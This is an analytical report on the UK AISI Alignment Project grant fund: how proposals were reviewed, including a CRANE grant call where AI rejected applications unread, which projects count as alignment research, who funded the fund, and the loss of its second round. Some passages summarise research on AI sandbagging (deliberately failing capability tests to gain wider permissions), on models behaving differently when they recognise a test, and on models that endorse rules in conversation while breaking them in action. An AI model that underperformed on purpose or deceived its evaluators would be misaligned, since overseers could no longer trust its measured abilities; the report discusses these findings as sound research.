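Someone who works on alignment can spot unrelated research relabelled as alignment much better than a general reviewer can. Suppose a computer vision group adds two paragraphs about deceptive AI to a plan for faster image recognition. A general reviewer may accept the wording, but a sponsor who works on alignment can ask which result would show that a model was deceiving its operators, and what a developer should do differently if the project succeeds. A group that had only changed its vocabulary would struggle to answer.

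However, sponsors could ask applicants such questions only after shortlisting them, and by then sponsors no longer had a vote. A sponsor who realised in the second week that a team had little interest in alignment could try to improve the project but not reject it. The help might even teach the team to write a more convincing proposal. Keeping sponsors off the panel makes the final decision fairer, but unless AISI passed on their impressions, the panel decided without hearing from the people who had talked to the applicants most.

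The other risk is that experts favour their own agenda. AISI wrote the list of research priorities and also supplied the people who first judged proposals against it. Given AISI's interest in debate, the theorist's proposal would probably have met a sympathetic reader. A researcher who wanted to prove that debate was a dead end might not have. This can happen without bad faith, because experts tend to think the problems they have spent years on are important.

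AISI's safeguard against advocacy bias came too late to prevent this. The independent panel could turn down a sponsor's favourite, but it couldn't rescue a proposal that a sponsor had rejected in September. AISI could estimate fairly cheaply how much this matters by asking outside experts to read a random 50 of the roughly 700 rejected expressions of interest. If the experts would have shortlisted five, that would suggest around 70 promising proposals had failed at the first stage.

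### The dispute over AI triage

Expert review is expensive, and funders have more and more applications to review. Applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to an analysis described in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that the growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The institute's director, James Wilsdon, thinks generative AI probably accounts for a significant part of the growth. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, which implies that an applicant's chance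 of success fell by more than 70%.

In the summer of 2026, one UKRI-funded call went much further than others to reduce the work of review. CRANE (2026), a network of cyber security researchers, offered about £580,000 in its *Call for Proposals*, with up to £50,000 for each project. The topics included protecting AI systems against unsafe behaviour and keeping people in control of them, so some applicants may have proposed work close to AI control. CRANE let each member lead only one proposal. It also warned that it might use AI tools in "initial assessment", but said reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and a panel would make the final rankings.

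On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) revealed that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any human read them. Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had agreed, after protests from academics, to review all the applications again. CRANE could cite its warning about AI tools. But applicants could reasonably have taken the promise of accountable reviewers to mean that a person would read their work, and it is hard to see who was accountable for a rejection that no reviewer had looked at.

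The best of the six models that Yusuf tested, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between the reviewers themselves. Its correlation with the reviewers' average score was 0.26. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, using that model to discard half of the applications would remove about three in ten of those that human reviewers ranked in the top tenth. Yusuf suggests a more modest use, such as quickly rejecting the very weakest proposals. The models in the study were small ones that anyone can download. Today's best models would probably do better, and CRANE's tool may have done better too.

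*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, 2024) describes a gentler way to use the technology. In a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, an algorithm flags immature proposals and a human overseer decides whether to remove them. This works only if the overseer reads the flagged proposals, and a busy one may approve the list without reading them.

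In September 2026 UKRI announced that it would test letting its own staff reject applications before expert review, and would limit applications to some popular calls. Salmon (2026) notes in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that limits shift work to universities, which may be less experienced at choosing between proposals. The effect could be severe for alignment, because few university research offices have anyone who knows the subject. If AISI had accepted only one application from each of the 466 institutions that applied, it would have had more than 330 fewer to read, but the institutions would have chosen which proposals it saw.

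UKRI also plans to run AI on past applications and compare its conclusions with the decisions people made. This is a sensible place to start, though it will measure agreement with reviewers who often disagree with each other. It may also overstate how well the AI would do on new applications, because past applicants weren't writing for a model. Once applicants know that a model will read their proposals first, they can test their drafts on a similar one and keep rewriting until they get a good result.

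## What the 60 grants pay for and how to judge whether it is alignment research

According to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, researchers in 42 countries applied, and the 60 winning projects came from eight. UK AISI presents the projects by discipline, including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. But a researcher in any of these disciplines can work on alignment or on something else, so judging whether a project is alignment research requires asking what would change if it succeeded.

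### Twelve of the projects

UK AISI described three winning projects when it announced the awards, and grantees or their institutions have described or named others. The table sorts twelve of these projects by their main intended result. A project counts as alignment if that result would change, predict or measure what an AI system tries to do, and as control if it would limit the damage whatever the system tries to do. Wider AI safety covers harm that doesn't depend on a misaligned system. General AI science covers work on how models learn, where the main result concerns no particular harmful behaviour.

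| Project | Lead researchers | Discipline | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Machine learning | Alignment |
| Models' awareness of tests | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Machine learning | Alignment |
| Stress tests of alignment midtraining | Arcadia Impact | Machine learning | Alignment |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Van Roy | Mathematics and statistics | Alignment |
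| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | Mathematics and statistics | Alignment |
| Corrective training after release | Kong | Mathematics and statistics | Alignment |
| Rare event risks for language models | Jiang | Mathematics and statistics | Wider AI safety |
| Mechanism and information design | Bergemann and Morris | Economics and game theory | Control |
| Game-theoretic safety guarantees | Jin | Economics and game theory | Control |
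| Designing Human-AI Interactions | Smolin and Dworczak | Economics and game theory | Unclear |
| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Silverstein and Ganguli | Physics | General AI science |
| Simulated physics data as a benchmark | Kahn | Physics | General AI science |

Six of the twelve are alignment projects, two are control, two are general AI science, one is wider AI safety and one is unclear. The proportions may well differ among the other 48. UK AISI chose its three examples to show the range of the portfolio, and Canada is probably overrepresented because CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that backs the fund, published summaries of its four projects.

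Some of the projects are easy to classify as alignment research. Van Roy will model how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk, and Duchi's team will study what data agents need to reflect honest human preferences (Stanford MS&E, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*). Kong will test whether corrective training after release can be trusted as a safety mechanism (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If it can't, developers would know that they need more fundamental safeguards.

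Jiang's project is harder to classify. It will estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect, using statistical tools that Amii (2026) describes as common in other fields that deal with rare events. One of the failures is jailbreaking, a form of misuse in which a person tricks a model into ignoring its rules. But the same statistics could estimate how often a misaligned agent would do something disastrous in a million tasks, provided it behaves the same way during tests. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, has a grant to study whether models behave differently when tested. The grant funds five full-time researchers for two years, who plan to release benchmarks, ways of probing models' internals, and recipes for deliberately training models to show the problem.

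Kahn will use simulated particle physics to generate training data whose true structure researchers know. They can check whether a model has learned that structure and how its learning changes with scale. This could help alignment researchers tell a model that learned the intended rule from one that learned a shortcut, but the summary mentions no misaligned behaviour. The call for Canadian applicants, CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement demande de propositions* (2025), listed the same eleven research areas as AISI and encouraged anyone who saw links with their own research to apply. Kahn's project easily meets that standard. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) gives only a title for the project by the economists Smolin and Dworczak, and it ends "Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust".

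If research on how models learn counts as alignment, both physics projects move into that category and the number of alignment projects rises from six to eight. Taking Smolin and Dworczak's title at face value, and treating incentives for AI systems as alignment rather than control, would bring the total to eleven.

### Scientist AI

A model trained on web text learns to imitate everything people write, including their lies and sales pitches. If a pill seller posts that a pill cures baldness, the model may learn to repeat the claim. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a "contextualization" system designed to address this by tracking where each piece of text came from and how trustworthy it is. The model could then learn that a pill seller made the claim, which is true whether or not the pill works. UK AISI expects this to help the model separate fact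 from opinion and pick up fewer undesirable behaviours from human writing.

The other half of the design has two components, a proposer that generates hypotheses and a verifier that checks them. If asked why a factory's machines keep breaking, the proposer might suggest a bad batch of bearings, and the verifier would judge whether the maintenance records support that explanation. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the verifier to minimise agency, roughly the pursuit of goals in the world, because a verifier with goals might benefit from a false verdict.

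The design could fail even if each part works as planned. Readable reasoning can still mislead, because a proposer trained to convince the verifier may learn to make obfuscated arguments, as can happen in debate. A system that only explains and predicts also doesn't replace the agents that companies already sell, so it lowers the risk from those agents only if someone uses it to supervise them or chooses it over them.

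The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also lists Bengio among the experts guiding the fund's direction and research focus. AISI's announcement names Bengio as LawZero's founder but doesn't mention this role. There is no sign that Bengio influenced the award, but it would have been better to disclose the role alongside the award.

### Mechanism and information design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people whose aims and knowledge are hidden, such as bidders in an auction. Information design is a special case in which the designer chooses what the players know but, as the survey *Information Design* puts it, "has no control over outcomes". UK AISI's summary of the project includes an example of each. The researchers would design rules for deployed AI systems and study when a system should remember or deliberately forget.

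One early result, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, September 2026), models an AI agent whose abilities, information and preferences the designer doesn't know. The agent reports what kind of system it is, for instance through its score on an evaluation, and the designer sets rewards or permissions accordingly. The key assumption is that a capable system can fail a test on purpose but a weak one can't pass a test that is beyond it. The paper then proves a version of the revelation principle, a standard result. The designer can consider only rules under which the agent reports honestly and then does as recommended, but those rules must also deter the agent from lying on the evaluation and then disobeying.

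Their analysis of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, is the clearest example. The right action, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human loses (a − θ)² when the agent takes action a, but an agent with bias b aims for θ + b. If the designer knows b and can only set an upper limit on the action, the best limit is the lower of 1 − b and the highest action the agent is capable of.

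Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy computing time, and the right amount to spend is between nothing and £100,000. A weaker model can handle orders up to £80,000 and overspends by £10,000. A stronger one can handle any order but overspends by £30,000. The best spending limits are £80,000 for the weaker model and £70,000 for the stronger one, so the stronger model gets a higher limit if it fails the capability test on purpose. If the two models are equally likely, the test is useless, because the company can do no better than set one limit of about £78,000 for both.

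If the biases are swapped, the weaker model should get a limit of £70,000 and the stronger one £90,000. The stronger model then has no reason to fail the test, the weaker one can't pass it, and the company does as well as if it had known everything from the start. Whether capability tests are useful for setting permissions therefore depends on whether more capable systems are better or worse aligned. This matters because several AI companies have safety policies that tie a model's release to its measured capabilities. The result is weaker if developers can expose hidden abilities, and Bergemann and colleagues mention that one way to do this is to add a little noise to the model.

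The paper also puts a value on interpretability, which it defines unusually narrowly as how certain the designer is about the AI agent's bias. With no limits on the agent, the expected loss is the square of the average bias plus its variance. An agent certain to overspend by £30,000 therefore has the same expected loss as one with a one in nine chance of overspending by £90,000 and otherwise no bias. Once the designer can set limits well, better average alignment and better interpretability each make the other more valuable.

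Other results use the fact that a reward in training is only a number, so the designer can make it as large as they like at no cost. In one example, a weaker AI monitor whose bias is unknown chooses how to reward a stronger system. The paper constructs a menu of reward schedules from which the monitor always picks one that leads the stronger system to do what the human wants. This works only if the monitor can observe the stronger system's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, and if both systems respond to rewards as the theory assumes. The paper calls its setting oversimplified and expresses the hope that it will lead to empirical work. None of its five examples concerns memory.

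### Energy Conserving Descent

An optimiser adjusts a model's parameters during training to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors. A common type works like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which drains the ball's energy until it settles in a valley. It is hard to predict which valley.

Energy Conserving Descent (ECD) removes the friction. The ball instead grows heavier as the loss falls, and it slows down because its total energy stays constant. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) gives the mass in a simple version as (F − F₀)^(−η), where F is the loss, F₀ is a guess at the lowest achievable loss, and η sets how strongly the method favours low loss. With η = 2, halving the remaining loss halves the speed. The ball therefore spends more time in low-loss regions. If its path is chaotic enough to explore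 the whole landscape, the probability density of ending at a particular setting of the d parameters is proportional to (F − F₀)^(−ηd/2). If that exponent were −10, halving the remaining loss would make a setting about a thousand times as likely.

ECD had worked in physics applications but trained transformers, the networks behind language models, poorly. Silverstein and colleagues trace this to a symmetry in the attention heads, which determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier word. Rotating two sets of parameters together in each head doesn't change the output. A theorem from physics shows that such a symmetry creates a conserved quantity, here a kind of angular momentum. Some of the ball's fixed energy then goes into spinning, which doesn't reduce the loss, and the path becomes less chaotic. The researchers break the symmetry by adding random numbers to the attention calculation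 and drawing new ones for each batch of training data.

They tested this on a model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The table gives the best loss from two runs of each optimiser, where lower is better. AdamW and SOAP are adaptive optimisers, which store more information about each parameter.

| Optimiser | Standard attention | Symmetry broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
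| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |

ECD nearly matched SOAP while using less memory. However, the average gain fell from 0.49 to 0.03 when the researchers switched the network's activation function to a more common one, and the improvement on logic puzzles was not statistically significant. The paper also appeared shortly before the grants were awarded, and it credits other funders.

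A bigger limitation for alignment is that the formula depends on a model's parameters only through the loss. If the coding agent that always reports the files it deletes and the one that reports them only when it expects a check fit the training data equally well, ECD gives every parameter setting that produces either agent the same probability density. Which kind of agent training produces would then depend on how many settings of each kind there are. ECD would make progress by making this question well defined, but it wouldn't answer it, because nobody knows how to count the settings.

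### Three tests for an alignment grant

A funder could reasonably require three things of an alignment project: an explanation of how its result would lower risk from misaligned AI, evidence that it would not have happened without the grant (additionality), and a main effect other than making AI more capable. AISI's Challenge Fund required the first two, asking for "clear pathways to impact" and additionality. The Alignment Project's five published criteria include the first, under relevance and actionability, but neither additionality nor a check on capabilities.

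Scientist AI has the shortest route. If the verifier is honest and reliable, developers can use it to check other systems' claims. The mechanism design project has a longer route because someone must first show that real models respond to incentives as the theory predicts. But its sandbagging result already gives AI companies a reason to check whether their stronger models are better or worse aligned. For ECD, UK AISI argues in its summary that predictable training leads to steering, and that steering leads to "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". The last step is unsupported because a formula that depends only on loss can't distinguish between the two kinds of solution.

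It is hard to tell from outside whether a grant led to work that would not have happened without it. LawZero was already developing Scientist AI, so its grant may have paid for faster progress or extra staff. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge funding only from the Alignment Project. Professors with permanent posts can write theory papers without a grant, but the fund may well have turned their attention to alignment. Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows* describes their paper as having gone viral, which is rare for mechanism design. Silverstein had support from the Simons Foundation and had worked on ECD since at least 2022, so the method did not need the Alignment Project. A large test of the method might have needed it, because the researchers blame their small samples on limited resources.

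One way to apply the capability test is to ask whether a company that cared nothing for safety would want the result. Such a company would have little use for most of the mechanism design paper, except perhaps to get better work out of its agents. It might want parts of Scientist AI, since a model that can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones is a better product. It would certainly want an optimiser that trains models as well as the best current methods but uses less memory. Silverstein and colleagues write at the start of their paper that the aim of improving transformers is to "further accelerate progress in artificial intelligence". UK AISI says the funded project will test whether the change to attention speeds up convergence and improves performance.

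The best reply is UK AISI's argument for funding learning theory, that nobody can steer training without understanding it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) similarly argues that developers need to understand how training data becomes a model's internal structure, because current methods shape the data and affect that structure only indirectly. The paper considers the objections that such understanding may be unnecessary for alignment or out of reach. It answers that people should not expect to be safe with only a shallow understanding of a powerful and dangerous technology.

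But this would justify funding almost any research on optimisers, including research that AI companies would happily pay for. The work on steering, which UK AISI says the project includes, would set it apart. For example, the team could train a few hundred small models on data that honest and check-sensitive reporting fit equally well, count how many models learn each kind of reporting, and test whether changing η or the loss function shifts the proportions as the theory predicts. That would clearly be alignment research. If the project instead produces only a faster optimiser and a set of loss curves, the fund will have paid for capabilities research. The extra harm would probably be small, because many people already work on optimisers, but the benefit to alignment would probably be small too.

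### Safetywashing and tests of safety progress

Ren and colleagues (2024) applied a similar test to benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, a paper named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains. They combined dozens of language models' scores on standard capability tests into one number per model, then correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was strong and positive for several well-known benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. The correlation was weak or negative for others, such as tests of social bias and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

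A correlated benchmark may still measure something valuable, since a model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer even if it became so by getting bigger. But the correlation matters to a public funder, because an improvement that arrives with the next generation of models doesn't need a grant. By this standard, validation loss, the main measure in the ECD paper, is about as far from a safety measure as possible, because AI companies use most of their computing power to reduce it.

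A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, either. Models may score well because they recognise the test. Bergemann and colleagues cite 2025 evidence that leading models can tell evaluations from real use at rates well above chance. Another early output of the Alignment Project shows how a test can miss a large change in behaviour even without deception.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that aims to give a model good motives before developers train it on specific tasks. Developers continue the model's early training on documents that describe the values they want, hoping these values will guide it in situations that later training doesn't cover. Earlier studies had found that some effects survive later training. The study was part of Arcadia Impact's project, which also received money from the charity Coefficient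 Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit. This second model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, though, the two models were hard to tell apart, and both endorsed the charter at about the same rate.

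The method also worked poorly for rules that the model had read about but never seen demonstrated in the later examples. For two such rules, reading about the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The charter documents made much less difference when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. Models that reasoned step by step sometimes chose profit even after quoting the charter word for word.

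The setting is artificial, and the paper notes that AI companies may do this kind of training differently. Even so, the project does well on all three tests. It gives developers a reason not to rely on a method that some of them use, and it doesn't make any model more capable. Companies have less reason than outsiders to look for flaws in their own methods, so the work might not have happened without outside money. But the project had two funders, so it is unclear how much depended on the Alignment Project.

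### Classifying research on a larger scale

Applying these tests to one project takes a long time, so people who map the whole field use shortcuts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended an existing collection of AI safety papers with work from individual authors and from 35 labs, ranging from the Center for AI Safety to Meta. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also goes by organisation, listing each lab's safety teams and public plans. It lists thirteen teams for Anthropic, including some that don't work on alignment in the narrow sense, such as those for societal impacts and the welfare of AI models.

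Sorting by organisation is quick and works well for labs that do little besides safety research, but it suits a fund meant to bring in outsiders badly. A collection built around known safety labs could easily miss an economist at Yale or a physicist at Stanford, and if it included everything they wrote, it would count auction theory and cosmology as AI safety.

The alternative is for people to read and classify each project, which is reliable only if they agree. There are few published figures on how well raters agree about what counts as alignment, and raw agreement can overstate reliability because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two people sort the 60 grants, and each calls 45 of them alignment. If each had chosen those 45 at random, they would still agree on about 62% of the grants on average. If they actually agree on 48 grants, or 80%, they achieve a little under half of the possible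 improvement over chance. This proportion, called Cohen's kappa, is 0.47 here, which most would consider only moderate.

AISI could produce a real figure because it has the full proposals. Two readers who hadn't worked on the awards could each sort all 60 grants in about a week, using a written rule. The list of projects they disagreed on would probably be more useful than the kappa, since AISI could use it to see which parts of its scope need clearer wording.

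## Who paid for the Alignment Project and what happened to its second round

UK AISI ran the Alignment Project, but at least a fifth of the money came from OpenAI. The fund had over £15 million when it opened in July 2025. By February 2026, when UK AISI announced the 60 awards, partners had added another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

### The backers

The list of backers grew from ten to sixteen between the launch and the awards.

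| Kind of backer | At launch, July 2025 | Added by February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments and public funders | UK AISI, UKRI, ARIA, Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| AI and cloud companies | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Foundations and non-profits | Schmidt Sciences, CIFAR, Halcyon Futures | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy |
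| Investors | Safe AI Fund | Sympatico Ventures |

Some of the project's funders gave cash for grants. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government, and Transformer reported that Anthropic would also provide computing. Credits are usually worth less to researchers than the same amount of cash, because they can spend them only with the company that issued them. A team that trains hundreds of small models might use £100,000 of credits for computing it would have bought anyway, but a mathematician working on a proof might use almost none.

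Companies could receive equity investments instead of grants. If a company does well, a £500,000 investment costs the backer less than a £500,000 grant and may earn a profit. The published totals don't show how much of the fund was cash, credits or investment.

### How much was public money

AISI's own contribution came from its department, but the announcements don't give the amount, so outsiders can only put an upper limit on the public share. Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million from the £27 million fund leaves £21.4 million, or 79%. If the total also includes all of AWS's credits, the limit falls to £16.4 million, or 61%. Whatever Anthropic, Microsoft, the foundations and the investors gave would lower it further. Governments may have paid for about half of the fund, but a third would also fit the published figures. British taxpayers paid only part of the public share, which also includes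 Canadian and Australian money.

Partners may have paid for much of the longer research. The one hint of this is in UK AISI's answers to applicants, where it recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but six to 24 months for the fund in general. By that guide, the ELLIS Institute's two-year grant would fit partner funding better than AISI's own.

Descriptions of the £27 million also changed. In February the UK government described it as "now available". By 13 August 2026, UK AISI said on the fund's website that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round. These descriptions can both be true, because OpenAI gave its money for the round already under way, and £27 million divided among 60 projects is £450,000 each, well within the fund's range of £50,000 to £1 million. "Available" therefore probably meant available to the first-round winners,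 with little or nothing held back for a second round. If the new money paid for a few more proposals after February, that would also explain the change from 60 projects to "over 60".

Money that AISI has awarded may not have reached researchers yet. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after teams report on their milestones, and its backers can stop paying if a project can't be completed. Spending by August was therefore probably well below £27 million.

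### Company influence

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's $7.5 million grant did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process". According to OpenAI, the grant would only let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The timing supports this, since AISI had planned to make its funding decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced the grant. Renaissance Philanthropy also helps administer the money, which puts another organisation between OpenAI and the researchers.

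OpenAI's statement covers only its own grant in the first round. The fund's rules also let some backers score applications by their own criteria, but UK AISI didn't name those backers or their criteria. Suppose a university team asks for £500,000 to test whether leading models hide their mistakes, and one of those models belongs to a backer. The backer could give the proposal a low score and decline to fund it. If AISI or a foundation could still fund the project, the low score would do little harm. But if it counted against the proposal with every funder, the backer would have something close to a veto. AISI's answers don't make clear which applied.

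Backers could also have influence after the award. AISI said it would decide any publication restrictions case by case, depending on who was paying, and that investor-backed projects might have commercial information to protect. Researchers own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Under these terms, an AI company could get access to the results. This is mostly good for alignment research, because a safety method is of little use if the companies that build advanced systems can't adopt it.

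Zico Kolter, one of the expert advisers listed by the UK AI Security Institute, is a less direct link: he also sits on OpenAI's board. He began advising the fund before OpenAI joined it, and there is no sign that he influenced any award. An advisory board without anyone from the industry would also know less about how companies train their models.

The size of the companies' contributions drew criticism too. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million a rounding error next to the trillions going into AI development, and questioned how seriously OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the government were taking the effort. OpenAI was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, and its grant was less than 0.001% of that. However, the same grant was about a fifth of the fund, so withdrawing it would affect the fund far more than OpenAI. A backer in that position may not need a formal say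 in selection, because the people running the fund know how much they would lose if it left.

The best argument for accepting the money is that it funds research the companies are unlikely to do themselves. OpenAI wrote that independent teams should pursue ideas that fit no single company's plans and would still matter if today's methods stopped working. The known awards are broadly consistent with this. Arcadia Impact's project has already given companies a reason to doubt one of their own training methods, so the corporate backers did not keep out all unwelcome research. AISI could largely settle how much the backers influenced the selection by publishing which of them scored and paid for each project.

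### ARIA's chair and Anthropic

ARIA and Anthropic both back the Alignment Project, and in September 2026 Matt Clifford briefly held senior posts at both. He was ARIA's founding chair and had earlier built the government taskforce that became AISI. On 2 September, it became public that he was Anthropic's new managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

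Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister to object. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called it "a clear conflict of interest" for someone at Anthropic to chair a public body that invests in research, much of it related to AI. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying the new job should not distract from ARIA's work.

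The government had already approved the arrangement. The science minister, McDonald (2026), wrote to Onwurah that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for public boards. In August they agreed that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, with safeguards to stop ARIA's information being used to the company's advantage. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) reports that ARIA has a commercial licence with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Clifford had no part in the licence discussions, which ARIA's executives handled behind an ethical wall with outside lawyers. Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper.

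Critics worried more about what Clifford knew than about any particular decision. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, objected that British startups would now compete against someone who was meant to champion them.

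The critics were right that staying out of certain decisions was not enough. It works when a decision clearly concerns one company, such as whether to renew its licence. But a decision to fund new ways of auditing AI models would affect Anthropic even if it never applied for the money, and an ARIA chair who avoided every such decision would miss much of the agency's work on AI. McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November under stricter terms, which covered decisions affecting the wider AI sector and ruled out new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic.

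None of this casts much doubt on the Alignment Project's first round. AISI announced the awards more than five months before officials learned about the job, and there is no evidence that Clifford helped choose them.

### The second round

When UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it promised that applications for the next round would open "this summer", and in March it still expected them to. By 13 August, it had replaced this with an unexplained notice that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. AISI directed readers to its general grants page for updates, but at the end of May that page listed only its two older schemes. By early December, AISI had apparently neither opened a second round nor explained the change.

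The cancellation mattered most to applicants who had been waiting for the second round. That round would have given the 41 teams that were shortlisted but won nothing a chance to use the weeks of expert help they had received. A team that turned down other work in the spring to prepare for a summer deadline would have learned by August that the round probably wouldn't happen.

There are three plausible explanations. If the first round used up the £27 million, a second would have needed new money, and no backer had publicly promised any. AISI may also have wanted to fund something else, since it still expected to give academic grants. Or it may no longer have had enough people. Besides helping applicants, the fund's research sponsors typically held monthly calls with the winners. Sixty projects would mean about three calls every working day, in addition to the work of reading new applications.

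Staffing seems the most likely of these, because several of the people behind the fund left that summer. But they may have left partly because they already knew there would be no second round.

### The departures to Resolution

In June 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory organisation, launched a non-profit called Sequent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch and quoted the founders' warning that "alignment is not on track". The founders renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a former colleague had just started a company called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

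Geoffrey Irving, the most senior of those who left, was AISI's chief scientist and had called alignment "urgent and under-resourced" when the government launched the fund. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the alignment team, and Resolution wrote that more of the team's researchers would join them. It said the team had run "the £30m Alignment Project", probably rounding up the same £27 million.

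Resolution wants stronger reasons to believe an advanced system is safe before anyone trains it. It plans to combine theory with experiments and use AI systems for much of the research. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley, California, and some researchers working remotely from London and elsewhere. Many of its topics, such as debate, learning theory and mechanism design, are also on the Alignment Project's research agenda.

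The founders said they didn't join an AI company because they wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles, and because they thought company research had narrowed to too few approaches. They did not explain why they left the government, but one likely reason is the amount of funding they wanted. They hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if the work went well. AISI had struggled to get anywhere near that much for alignment, even with fifteen partners.

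Resolution soon exceeded its first target. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, the full sum is about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's total, and the base grant alone is about three times that total. Coefficient Giving, the only funder so far, took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant, whereas AISI took nearly seven months from launching its fund to announcing the winners.

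The comparison is a little unfair to AISI, which had to sort through more than 800 applications, while Coefficient Giving was backing one team led by well-known researchers. But it shows why people who want to move quickly might prefer a foundation. The departures may well be a gain for alignment research overall, since the same people now have far more money.

However, Resolution doesn't replace the second round. An economist with an idea about AI incentives who wanted to stay at a university could have applied to AISI. Resolution mostly plans to hire experienced researchers for its own teams and has only a small budget for outside grants. It acknowledged that it might reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. The government also lost some of the staff best able to judge whether a proposal was really about alignment.

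### The extra £120 million for AISI

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the Budget's whole package for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million.

The Treasury said AISI's money was for understanding AI's capabilities and risks through testing and research, and for developing technical standards. It named no sum for alignment. Some of the research may well be on alignment, particularly if AISI rebuilds its team, but the announcement doesn't require it. The emphasis on standards matches *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech twelve days earlier in which the AI minister (Narayan, 2026) gave AISI a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of standards.

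The Treasury was much more specific about other parts of the package, setting aside £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory and £25 million for a fund to support companies working on AI and cyber security. The laboratory will rely on AI companies far more than the Alignment Project did, because OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice the laboratory's public funding.

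Lack of money is therefore a weaker explanation for any further delay than it was in August. Repeating the whole first round would cost less than a quarter of the £120 million, even if no outside partner contributed. AISI would still need to find enough people to run it.

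## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its change of purpose

UK AISI asked two open questions and let researchers propose answers, whereas ARIA's Programme Directors choose an answer first. A complexity theorist who wants to prove a result about debate could apply to the Alignment Project, but would fit Safeguarded AI only if the proof helped with the director's design.

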